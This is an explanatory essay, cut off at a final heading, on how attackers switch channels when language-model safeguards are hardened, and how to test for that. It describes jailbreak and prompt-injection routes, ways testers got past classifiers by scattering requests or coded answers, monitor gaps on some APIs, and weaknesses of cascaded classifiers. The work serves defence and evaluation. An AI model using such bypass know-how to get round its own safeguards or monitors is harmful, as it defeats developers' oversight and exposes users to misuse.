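# Attack displacement across AI safeguards, and how to evaluate several attack channels together

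## Attack channels, safeguard layers and displacement

In language model security, attack displacement occurs when attackers switch to another route or method because the one they were using became harder. Companies that release language models protect them with safeguards, which attackers try to get past. Some attackers want help that the company prohibits, such as a working software exploit or instructions for making a toxin. Others want to hijack a model while it is working for someone else. When the company blocks one route, an attacker may give up or switch to another, and a test of only the blocked route shows the same improvement in both cases.

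The term "displacement" comes from criminology, where researchers study whether offenders respond to policing by changing place, time, target or method. They also look for the reverse, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in neighbouring places that the police did nothing to protect. For language models, this would mean fewer attacks on an unprotected target after a developer protects a related one.

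### The safeguards around a deployed model

A deployed model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives a fairly complete account of the safeguards against harmful answers.

The innermost safeguard is trained refusal, in which the model learns during training to decline prohibited requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of disguised cyberattack requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI built the set from prompts that attacker models wrote specifically to beat earlier GPT models.

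Classifiers are separate models that check another model's inputs and outputs. An input classifier scores the prompt, an output classifier scores the answer, and either can block the response. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such a pair at Anthropic on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier updated its score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it could stop an answer midway. On attack prompts not used in training, the classifiers raised the refusal rate from 14% to over 95%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) proposed an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt that produced it.

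An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of harmful content in a model's activations, the large arrays of internal numbers the model computes as it writes. The model produces these arrays anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In Astra's case, a suspicious pattern pauses the text on its way to the user while a second check determines whether to block it.

Account enforcement targets the person sending the messages. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper review, and may then apply stricter refusals, cut off sensitive capabilities or ban them. Vetted access reduces restrictions for organisations that prove who they are. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit at the standard setting and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders. That difference makes a vetted account worth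 stealing, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists capability limitation as a common mitigation. The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data or makes the model unlearn it after training.

### Channels, attacks and ways of counting

Each of these mechanisms is a safeguard layer. A channel is a route by which an attacker can reach a harmful result, such as the chat window, a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train the model further on their own data), or a web page that the model reads. Channels are substitutable when the same attacker can reach the same harmful goal through any of them. Chat and fine-tuning are substitutable for someone who wants prohibited instructions. A web page containing malicious text is little use to that person, but it may be useful to someone trying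 to steal another user's email.

In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get a model to do what its developer forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in content that the model reads while working for that user.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most prohibited requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon, for example, needs reliable help at many steps and cannot check the answers. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and gave them ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming, nobody found a single method that drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

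Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attack succeeds. The rate is hard to interpret without its unit. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of queries in an internal test of indirect prompt injection. On 1,810 attacks selected by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the units do not explain the whole gap, but repeated attempts alone can raise the success rate substantially. An attack that works on 5% of tries will succeed at least once in 15 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

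Cost to success is the time, money, skill or number of attempts an attacker needs before an attack works. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, four universal jailbreaks against the older pair of classifiers took 27 hours on average, by the testers' own estimates. The only one against the newer exchange classifier took 100 hours. That is a single case, and the counts of high-risk vulnerabilities are also small, at 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The observed rate roughly halved, but with only two events in the newer system, the true rate could easily be as high as before.

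An adaptive attacker changes method after learning how the defence responds. Many published evaluations only replayed fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences adaptively and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code that checked answers before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter was protecting embedded secrets, and code can search for a known secret far more easily than for harmful advice.

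### Layers in series, channels in parallel

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions to get safety through redundancy. This redundancy applies within each channel, where an attack has to pass every layer, but an attacker needs to get through only one of the channels.

Suppose a chat window has two layers that each stop 90% of attacks, and a fine-tuning service for the same model has two layers that each stop 50%. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get through chat and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% get through fine-tuning. An attacker who makes one attempt on each channel succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.75, or 25.75%. The developer can now improve one layer:

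| | Success through chat | Success through fine-tuning | Success through at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 25% | 25.75% |
| One chat layer raised from 90% to 99% | 0.1% | 25% | 25.08% |
| One fine-tuning layer raised from 50% to 90% | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |

A tenfold improvement on chat lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by less than one percentage point, though it would look excellent in a chat-only test. Multiplying the rates for the layers within a channel is also optimistic. If every attack that beats the trained refusal also beats the classifier, the second layer adds nothing and the starting rate for chat is 10%.

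Two classifiers do not give series protection if the second checks only what the first flags, because an attacker then has to evade only one of them. To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a lightweight classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, roughly a tenth of the total, to a stronger one. Astra's misuse monitor has a similar two-tier design. If each stage independently misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 19%, whereas two classifiers that could each block on their own would miss 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compensated by setting the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

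When one safeguard layer works, it is easy to overlook weaknesses in the others. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether a later OpenAI model would help evade the screening of DNA orders. All three configurations with production safeguards refused every request. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1%. The trained refusal had almost vanished for this task, which the production results could not have shown. This mattered because, as SecureBio points out, a jailbreak may bypass the classifiers and OpenAI may disable them for trusted users. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request with the classifiers off.

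Protection can also come from the company hosting the model. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a paper on systems in which several models work together, reports no leaks in 90 attacks on GPT-5, but Microsoft Azure's filter had blocked 54 of them. Llama also had no leaks, and it handled all 90 attacks itself. A customer who moved GPT-5 to a host without that filter could not assume the same result.

*False Floors* (2026) looks at two parallel routes into AI agents. In one collection of attacks, injections through a web browser succeeded in 0 of 140 attempts on two frontier models. In another, attacks through skill files (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task) succeeded 50.5% of the time across five undefended models. The attacks and test designs differed, so the figures cannot rank the two channels, but they do show that a zero success rate on one channel is weak evidence about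 the other.

A safeguard layer may not cover every interface to the same model. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model itself, but does not run this monitor on its Chat Completions API. On another API, some requests have no persistent conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot link them into a single history.

### What counts as displacement

A finding counts as displacement only if something made one channel or method harder and attackers moved to a substitute because of this. Several other kinds of findings can be mistaken for displacement.

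An attack transfers when it works unchanged on a model other than the one it was designed for. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes transfer from adaptive attack. In its transfer setting, the attacker reuses web pages optimised against another agent, without querying the new target or refining the pages. Transfer is a property of the attack, and it can be high or low even if no attacker has switched targets. *False Floors* cites automatically optimised injections that were developed on open-weight models and succeeded less than 2% of the time on three of four frontier models and 7.7% of the time on the fourth. An attacker whose method transfers can switch models with almost no extra work.

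A better attack on the same channel is different from displacement. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences by using stronger searches on the same inputs those defences were supposed to guard, which lowers the estimate of how strong the defences were originally. The two are harder to tell apart when attackers stay on a channel but change the kind of attack. This is displacement of method if a fix defeated the old kind and so pushed them to the new one, but it is a better attack if the new kind would have been their best choice even before the fix.

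Some weaknesses that seem to result from displacement existed all along. One submission to Sharma and colleagues looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the content. Testing exposed the error; no earlier fix had pushed attackers towards it. A team that examines a second channel only after repairing the first will see every old weakness there as new. Updates can also introduce weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of those models after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. If an attack starts working after such a regression, the regression can explain it without displacement.

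Even with these set aside, "displacement" has two senses, which need different evidence. One is that another route exists, which testers can show. Cunningham and colleagues did so for the older classifiers. Their testers got past the input classifier by scattering a request across harmless material, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in coded terms. This was displacement of method within the chat channel, and it left the attacker with a noticeably worse assistant. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a less damaging version could be found.

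Whether real attackers take such a detour depends on how burdensome it is and what else they could do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. The ban made one route harder for known operators. To show displacement, an investigator would have to find the same operators afterwards on new accounts or another company's model, and have some reason to think the ban sent them there. OpenAI's threat model for Astra also includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. The company considers that route open, but showing that attackers turned to it after a fix would require records of their activity.

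## When a blocked attacker switches, and what the defender gains

Economists who study crime and terrorism usually assume that an attacker weighs costs against rewards. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses because both economise on scarce resources. When one type of attack becomes more expensive, a group will switch to a similar type. The same idea gives a simple model of when someone attacking a language model will switch channels.

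Suppose the harmful result is worth V to the attacker, and one attempt through a given channel costs c and succeeds with probability p. The expected gain from that attempt is p·V − c. The attacker picks the channel with the highest expected gain and gives up if every channel's expected gain is negative. An attacker who can keep trying needs an average of 1/p independent attempts to succeed, at an average total cost of c/p, so the best channel is the one with the lowest c/p.

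An attacker's choice of method can depend on whether they get more than one attempt. Suppose a quick prompt takes 2 hours to write and works 30% of the time, while an elaborate one takes 6 hours and works 90% of the time. Both take about 6.7 hours of work per success on average, so an attacker who can keep trying has no reason to prefer either. If the developer bans each account after one failure and new accounts are hard to get, the elaborate prompt has three times the expected net value, because 0.9V − 6 is three times 0.3V − 2, where V is the value of a success measured in hours of work. A limit on attempts can therefore push attackers towards more careful methods without making any single attempt harder.

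### A worked example

Suppose an attacker can reach the same result through a single prompt, a long conversation or a fine-tuning service, and the developer then hardens the model against single prompts. The costs to success below are invented and include failed attempts.

| Route | Hours of expert work before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2 | 50 |
| Long conversation | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 |
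| Cheapest route | 2 | 6 |

A test of single-prompt attacks would show a 25-fold improvement, but the attacker needs only three times as long as before. Making the single-prompt attack take 7 hours would have had the same effect on this attacker as making it take 50.

What attackers do after a block depends on how much the result is worth to them. Suppose that of 100 attackers, 40 would spend up to 4 hours, 30 up to 8 hours and 30 up to 20 hours. All of them used the single prompt until it was blocked. The 40 least motivated then give up, and the other 60 switch to long conversations. Displacement is already partial, even though every attacker in this version is an expert who knows all the options.

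More realistic assumptions reduce it further. Learning to run a long conversation attack might take 3 hours, which brings the total to 9 and drives out everyone who would spend only 8. Some attackers are novices who would need far longer than an expert. Others have never heard of the alternative. The table adds these assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption added | Give up | Switch |
|---|---|---|
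| None | 40 | 60 |
| Learning the new method takes 3 hours | 70 | 30 |
| Half of the remaining 30 are novices who would need 30 hours | 85 | 15 |
| A third of the remaining 15 do not know about other routes | 90 | 10 |

The ten who switch are the most motivated, skilled and well-informed of the original hundred. If they caused most of the harm, a 90% fall in the number of attackers would overstate the benefit considerably. The 3 hours of learning also matter less to someone planning many attacks, since spread over ten attacks they add only 18 minutes to each.

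### Displacement in crime prevention

Criminologists have found much the same influences on offenders. According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a police guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on offenders' motivation, their familiarity with other places and methods, and the opportunities nearby. For example, after street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had worked there because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave up when it became harder.

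Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making crimes harder or riskier to commit with measures such as window locks and cameras. These evaluations had looked for side effects about 570 times in all. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each case was consistent with displacement or with diffusion of benefits. They found displacement in 26% of cases and diffusion in 27%. The Center's guide breaks the results down by type:

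| Type of change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (another place) | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence (another kind of crime) | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target (another type of victim or object) | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical (another method) | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal (another time) | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion appeared about equally often overall only because of the spatial results. Across the 300 non-spatial examinations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Attackers on language models mostly change method or target, and evaluators examined those changes far less often than moves to another location.

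The percentages measure how often a side effect appeared, not how large it was. Guerette and Bowers had suitable data on size from 13 studies, all on spatial displacement. When crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Some displacement may have gone unnoticed, since offenders can move to a jurisdiction that shares no data or switch to a crime that victims rarely report.

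A less encouraging result comes from Bogotá, where Blattman, Green and colleagues randomised 1,919 streets in an eight-month trial of doubled police patrols and improved city services (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). Crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring streets. In a 2019 working paper on the same experiment, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, but found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes across the city. One interpretation they offer is that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion.

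Someone trying to get a working exploit out of a language model has a sustained motive, so Bogotá's property crime is probably the better comparison for serious misuse. The London result fits users who try a jailbreak out of curiosity and lose interest when it fails.

### Airport metal detectors and chip cards

Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973, mainly to stop hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied what happened to other kinds of terrorism, using quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988. They combined vector autoregression, which predicts the level of each type of attack from past levels of every type, with intervention analysis, which estimates how a series shifts once a policy begins. This let them look for changes in several types of attack together after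 each of six policies.

Hijackings fell after the metal detectors were introduced, but *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports increases in kidnappings, assassinations and incidents in which attackers barricaded themselves with hostages. Attacks classed as diplomatic incidents fell along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler call types of attack complements if they rise and fall together, and substitutes if they replace one another. A fall in a complement resembles diffusion of benefits.

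The pattern makes sense if kidnapping and hijacking serve the same goals. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) points out that both can bring ransoms, prisoner releases and media attention. But kidnapping was no substitute for a hijacker who wanted to reach Cuba to seek asylum. The same safeguard may therefore displace some attackers and stop others.

A later meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled the results of five studies of airport security, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime policies. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

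These numbers are consistent with almost complete displacement but cannot establish it. The total is not statistically significant, so it could also reflect a moderate net gain or loss. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely analysed the same events. Airports also did not introduce metal detectors at random, and other changes in terrorism during the early 1970s could have affected the trends. A systematic review, as summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

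Counting attacks also leaves out how harmful they were. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Criminologists call displacement benign when the replacement crime does less harm than the original, but here it may have done more. The detectors also lost some of their effect. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981 after attackers found ways around them, including plastic guns. Similarly, the hardened prompt in the worked example would not stay at 50 hours.

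Payment cards are a case closer to computing. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how fraud changed after British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. Criminals continued to clone British cards but withdrew the money at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud on remote purchases, where the seller never sees the card, rose far above the banks' forecasts. Online shopping was also growing, so some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. The foreign withdrawals are stronger evidence of displacement because criminals used the same kind of cloned card and changed only where they used it.

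The banks had predicted which fraud would fall, but misjudged how quickly criminals would adapt. By the time many banks began issuing card readers that check PINs for online purchases, fraud had already moved to those purchases.

### The economics of the weakest link

When attackers can choose freely among routes, the easiest one determines how secure the system is. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares this weakest-link problem with other ways effort can combine, using the example of a city defended by walls. If one wall's strength depends on everyone's work, total effort matters. If the wall varies in height, only its lowest point matters, as in the weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, Varian calls it a best-shot problem.

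When attackers can substitute one channel for another, the system is only as secure as its weakest channel (a weakest-link problem). A single channel with several layers is as secure as its strongest layer if any attack that beats that layer also beats the rest (a best-shot problem).

Varian mainly considers what happens when different people look after different parts of a system. In the weakest-link case, nobody benefits from putting in more effort than the least committed person, so reliability depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If separate teams run a company's chat product and its fine-tuning service, the team that gains less from security can set the level of security for both. When costs differ, adding people makes the system less reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone whose cost of effort is very high. A company that keeps adding ways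 to use its model has the same problem.

Varian finds that a negligence rule can fix this, although making each party pay for the other's losses does not generally do so. The rule sets a required level of care and charges only those who fall below it. A developer could apply the same idea internally by requiring, before launch, that a successful attack on any channel take at least a set amount of effort.

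All of this assumes that the defender knows which link is weakest. Böhme and Moore instead model a defender who has only rough estimates of what each of many possible attacks would cost. Each attack has its own defence. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, uses the cheapest undefended attack if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack before the next round.

In their numerical example, a successful attack causes a loss of $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. The cheapest of 25 possible attacks costs $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the twelfth attack costs $26,000 and is not worth making. A defender who knows the costs can therefore stop all attacks with eleven defences. The table shows how this changes as the true costs scatter more widely around the defender's estimates:

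| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | Defences bought, with no later chance to add more | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, with more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), a defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. The attacks show where protection is needed, so the defender spends less on defences against attacks that nobody would have made. At high uncertainty, a defender who has to buy everything at once buys nothing, because it has too little information to choose well. Defending only after an attack can therefore be rational, and a record of successful attacks does not by itself prove negligence.

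The argument for waiting holds only if each loss is small enough to absorb and the defender notices the attack and fixes the weakness before the next round. Böhme and Moore say that their model covers only the defender's private costs, not harm to others. If a language model gave useful help with a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and even one successful attack could be unacceptable. Waiting makes more sense for minor policy violations that the developer can detect and correct.

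Finding weaknesses before release reduces the defender's need to wait for attacks to reveal them. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work done during software development, which lowers the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Testing a language model on every channel before launch could have the same effects. In Böhme and Moore's table, reducing uncertainty from σ = 4 to σ = 1 cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1% for a defender who can add defences later.

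### Where to spend the next hour of hardening

The model implies a rule for dividing a security budget. If the attacker's substitutable routes are ordered from lowest to highest cost to success, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, only c₁ limits the attacker. Raising c₁ helps until it reaches c₂. The attacker then switches, and further work on the first route alone gains nothing. To gain more, the developer has to raise both costs together until they reach c₃, and then raise all three.

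Each step therefore costs more than the last. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be what the developer pays to make each route take the attacker one hour longer. Raising the minimum by an hour costs r₁ at first, then r₁ + r₂, then r₁ + r₂ + r₃. The developer should stop when another hour of attacker effort is worth less than this sum. Varian's solution for the weakest-link case has the same form, with everyone putting in equal effort until the combined benefit of a little more equals the combined cost.

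In the worked example, the developer added 48 hours to the single prompt, and the least time an attacker needed rose from 2 hours to 6. Suppose adding an hour of difficulty takes the same resources on every route. The developer could then have added 20 hours to the single prompt, 16 to the long conversation and 12 to fine-tuning, bringing all three to 22 hours. All hundred attackers would give up, because none was willing to spend more than 20 hours. In the simplest version of the example, 60 would carry on if the developer spent all the resources on the single prompt.

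A layer that covers several channels can be an even better investment. In the original example, an attack takes 2 hours by single prompt, 6 by conversation and 10 by fine-tuning, so a layer that adds 10 hours to each raises the minimum to 12. To reach 12 with separate improvements, the defender would have to add 10 hours to the single prompt, 6 to the conversation and 2 to fine-tuning. The shared layer is therefore worth building if it costs the defender less than adding those 18 hours separately. Account enforcement is a natural candidate if it links the same person's activity across all three channels. However, one flaw in a shared layer weakens every channel at once.

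If fine-tuning would give the attacker a more harmful result than chat, making both take equal effort would leave fine-tuning more attractive, so the developer should compare p·V − c across channels instead. Which routes are easiest also differs between attackers, and a developer worried mainly about experts should use the effort experts would need. Outside alternatives limit what the developer can achieve alone. If an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, offers the same help for 15 hours of work, raising the developer's own minimum from 15 to 22 hours only sends the attacker to that model.

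### Is hardening one channel pointless?

Critics often object that reducing opportunities for crime only moves it around. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* calls these critics "displacement doomsters". The equivalent objection for language models is that blocking single-prompt attacks achieves nothing while attackers can still use long conversations and fine-tuning.

This would be true if the next route cost the attacker no more than the old one. In the worked example it cost three times as much, and 40 of the 100 attackers gave up, even with learning costs and novices left out. Attackers who switch may also get less for their effort. The workarounds that Cunningham and colleagues' testers used, for example, weakened the model's answers.

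Hardening one route also delays attackers who switch to another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to find new places or learn new methods, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime. A developer can use that time to strengthen the route attackers would try next. The delay helps much less if the developer waits until attackers have moved, as many British banks did before issuing card readers.

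The objection is stronger when the alternatives are nearly as easy. If the long conversation took 2.5 hours instead of 6, hardening the single prompt would add only half an hour to the attacker's work. The Bogotá experiment may be a real example, since the next street was close by and offered similar opportunities.

Hardening a channel can even make things worse if it moves attackers to a more harmful route, as may have happened with kidnappings, or to one the developer monitors less closely. Developers can therefore benefit from asking, before they strengthen a channel, where its attackers would go and whether anyone would detect them there.

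### Copied methods

The comparison with crime is weakest on skill. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and others can use it without understanding why it works, while a burglar who learns to defeat a new lock can't quickly pass that ability to thousands of strangers. Familiarity, skill and time limit displacement among burglars, but they matter much less for AI attacks once a written method is available.

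The time needed to succeed then includes both developing a method and using it. If development takes D hours, each use takes u hours, and N people use the method once each, the average time per person is D/N + u. Suppose the long conversation attack takes 6 hours to develop but 15 minutes to follow from instructions, which makes it the fastest route for everyone except its inventor. Those 15 minutes are less than the 2 hours a single prompt took before the developer hardened anything, so the 40 attackers who gave up can return. Estimates of expert hours can therefore badly overstate the protection against people who only have to follow instructions.

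Some obstacles remain no matter how widely a method spreads. Each attacker may still need an account that passes identity checks, money for a fine-tuning job, or enough knowledge to tell whether the model's answer is correct. Safeguards that create such obstacles should hold up better than safeguards that only make a method hard to find.

Diffusion of benefits may be weaker for language models too. Criminologists attribute this diffusion partly to offenders not knowing how far a new measure extends, so they also avoid nearby places it doesn't cover. A person attacking a language model can often test another channel from home within minutes, risking little more than the loss of an account.

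Copying also helps the defender. A developer that learns of a published method can update the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a city has to replace its locks door by door. An attacker with a valuable method therefore has a reason to keep it private. Fewer people can then use the method, but the developer also has a harder time finding it.

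## Setting up a test that can detect displacement

Before releasing a fix, a developer can test whether it would push attackers to another channel. The test requires results from the repaired channel and the unchanged ones, before and after the fix, and some of the testers must be free to switch channels.

### The goal and the attacker

The tester starts by naming one harmful goal and one type of attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when attack success rates are comparable, defines a threat model by its criterion for success, the range of goals it covers and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information. The tester might specify a professional programmer who wants a working exploit for a known flaw in widely used software and has an ordinary paid account, $500 and 40 hours.

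The criterion for success has to match the harm. One of OpenAI's biological threat models involves a novice pursuing a known pathogen. This attacker would need help at many steps, so a test that counted one prohibited answer as success would overstate what the novice can achieve. OpenAI treats an expert pursuing a novel pathogen as a separate case, and testers should too, since the expert may need less help and have access to more channels.

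The goals must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten prompts on political activities from an earlier jailbreak study and checked them against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. If a test includes many prompts that a model is right to answer, those answers make the model look broken on every channel before and after the fix, so the fix appears less effective than it was.

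### Listing the channels and finding substitutes

The next step is to list every channel open to this attacker, including those that other teams or companies run. A general inventory might look like this:

| Channel | Attacker | Access needed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, by single prompt or long conversation | User | An account | Prohibited help |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer | A paid account and training data | Prohibited help from an altered model |
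| Several sessions or accounts | User | Time, or more than one account | Prohibited help pieced together from harmless-looking parts |
| Vetted account | Impostor or thief | False or stolen credentials | Prohibited help with fewer restrictions |
| Another company's model, or an open-weight one | User | An account there, or suitable hardware | Prohibited help |
| Web page, email or shared document | Third party | A way to place text where the model will read it | Data theft or unauthorised actions against the user |
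| Skill file or outside tool | Third party | A user who installs it | Data theft or unauthorised actions against the user |

A test should include only channels that the same attacker could switch between. For each row, the tester checks whether the named attacker can get access and would get the result they want. For someone seeking help with a weapon, the first five rows could all meet both conditions, but the last two would not. A third party who plants text in a web page might switch to email, but has no use for a fine-tuning service that only changes their own copy of the model.

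A product feature can fall into both groups. A document sent by a stranger may carry an indirect prompt injection, but a user who uploads a document containing their own disguised request is prompting the model in another form. A tester who lists "file upload" as one channel would mix the two.

Criminologists face a similar choice when deciding where to look for displaced crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends areas that offenders have a logical reason to move to, that are proportionate in size to the protected area, and that no other intervention affects. These criteria also work for attack channels. Fifty displaced attackers would go unnoticed among millions of ordinary API requests, but they might double the number of suspicious fine-tuning jobs. If the developer tightens its screening of fine-tuning data in the same week it hardens chat,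 the tighter screening may hide any displacement to fine-tuning.

Blocked attackers may switch to something other than the most similar product. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, evaluated a seven-week police operation in Camden, New Jersey. To decide where crime might move, they asked officers how far offenders would travel and considered barriers such as a river and marshes. They also note that offenders may skip the surrounding streets and go to a similar place further away. Experienced red-teamers can supply similar knowledge about models. They might expect a user blocked in chat to try a rival's chatbot long before paying for a fine-tuning job.

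### Measuring every channel before and after

The tester then attacks every channel in the group on both the old and new versions of the system. The results from the old version show which weaknesses already existed.

Everything except the fix should stay the same. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, list six things that a safety test has to specify:

- which behaviours count as harmful
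- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets, and when the test stops
- how the grader treats refusals and partial answers
- how much the defence harms legitimate use
- which model version, system prompt, settings and tool permissions the test covers

If a report omits any of these, two success rates that look comparable may measure different things. The last item is easy to get wrong. For example, OpenAI ran its jailbreak evaluations of Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the results are evidence about the model's trained refusals. Comparing them with a fine-tuning test of the complete system would mix the effect of changing the attack channel with the effect of adding the other safeguards.

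A fair test across channels gives each tester the same time and money, rather than the same number of attempts, and records whether they reach the goal. Attempts are not comparable because a chat message takes seconds, while a fine-tuning job may take hours and costs money. There is little established practice to copy, since Chouldechova and colleagues limit their analysis to prompting because fine-tuning attacks need a different setup.

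Attackers also learn, so testers who spent a week on the old version will be better at attacking the new one. This makes the fix look weaker than it is, and the other channels seem to have got worse. The simplest remedy is to assign testers to the two versions at random and test both at the same time. With automated attackers, the experimenter can erase what they have learned. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the adaptive attacker got up to ten rounds of queries and carried nothing over from one page or defence to the next.

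Ulurmak and Kurban recommend testing a defence both with attacks held back during its development and with attackers who adapt to it. The held-back attacks show whether the protection extends beyond the examples the developer trained on, and the adaptive attackers show whether another method now works. If a chat fix does well against the held-back attacks but badly against adaptive attackers, attackers can probably get around it without leaving chat.

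### Letting attackers choose

Tests of separate channels show how difficult each one is. To see which channel people would use, the tester needs another group of attackers who are given the goal and the budget and can use any channel on the list, switching whenever they like. The tester records which channel each person starts with, when and why they switch, how much they spend on each channel, and whether they succeed.

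Suppose 50 people attack each version in this way, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through chat | 30 | 6 |
| Succeeded through fine-tuning | 5 | 17 |
| Failed within the budget | 15 | 27 |

Successes through chat fell by 24 and successes through fine-tuning rose by 12, so displacement cancelled half of the improvement. The overall success rate still fell from 70% to 46%. Even with a hundred testers, the estimate of this fall is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 43 percentage points.

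Telling only half the testers which channels exist would also show how much displacement depends on knowing the alternatives. The informed half would represent attackers after someone has published a guide to those channels.

Testers are still an imperfect substitute for real attackers. They don't risk prosecution, and somebody else usually pays for the fine-tuning job, so they may switch channels more readily than most attackers would. Paying them for success instead of by the hour makes their incentives more realistic. A fixed budget can have the opposite effect and understate switching, because a determined attacker who fails in 40 hours may carry on for months.

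### The weighted displacement quotient

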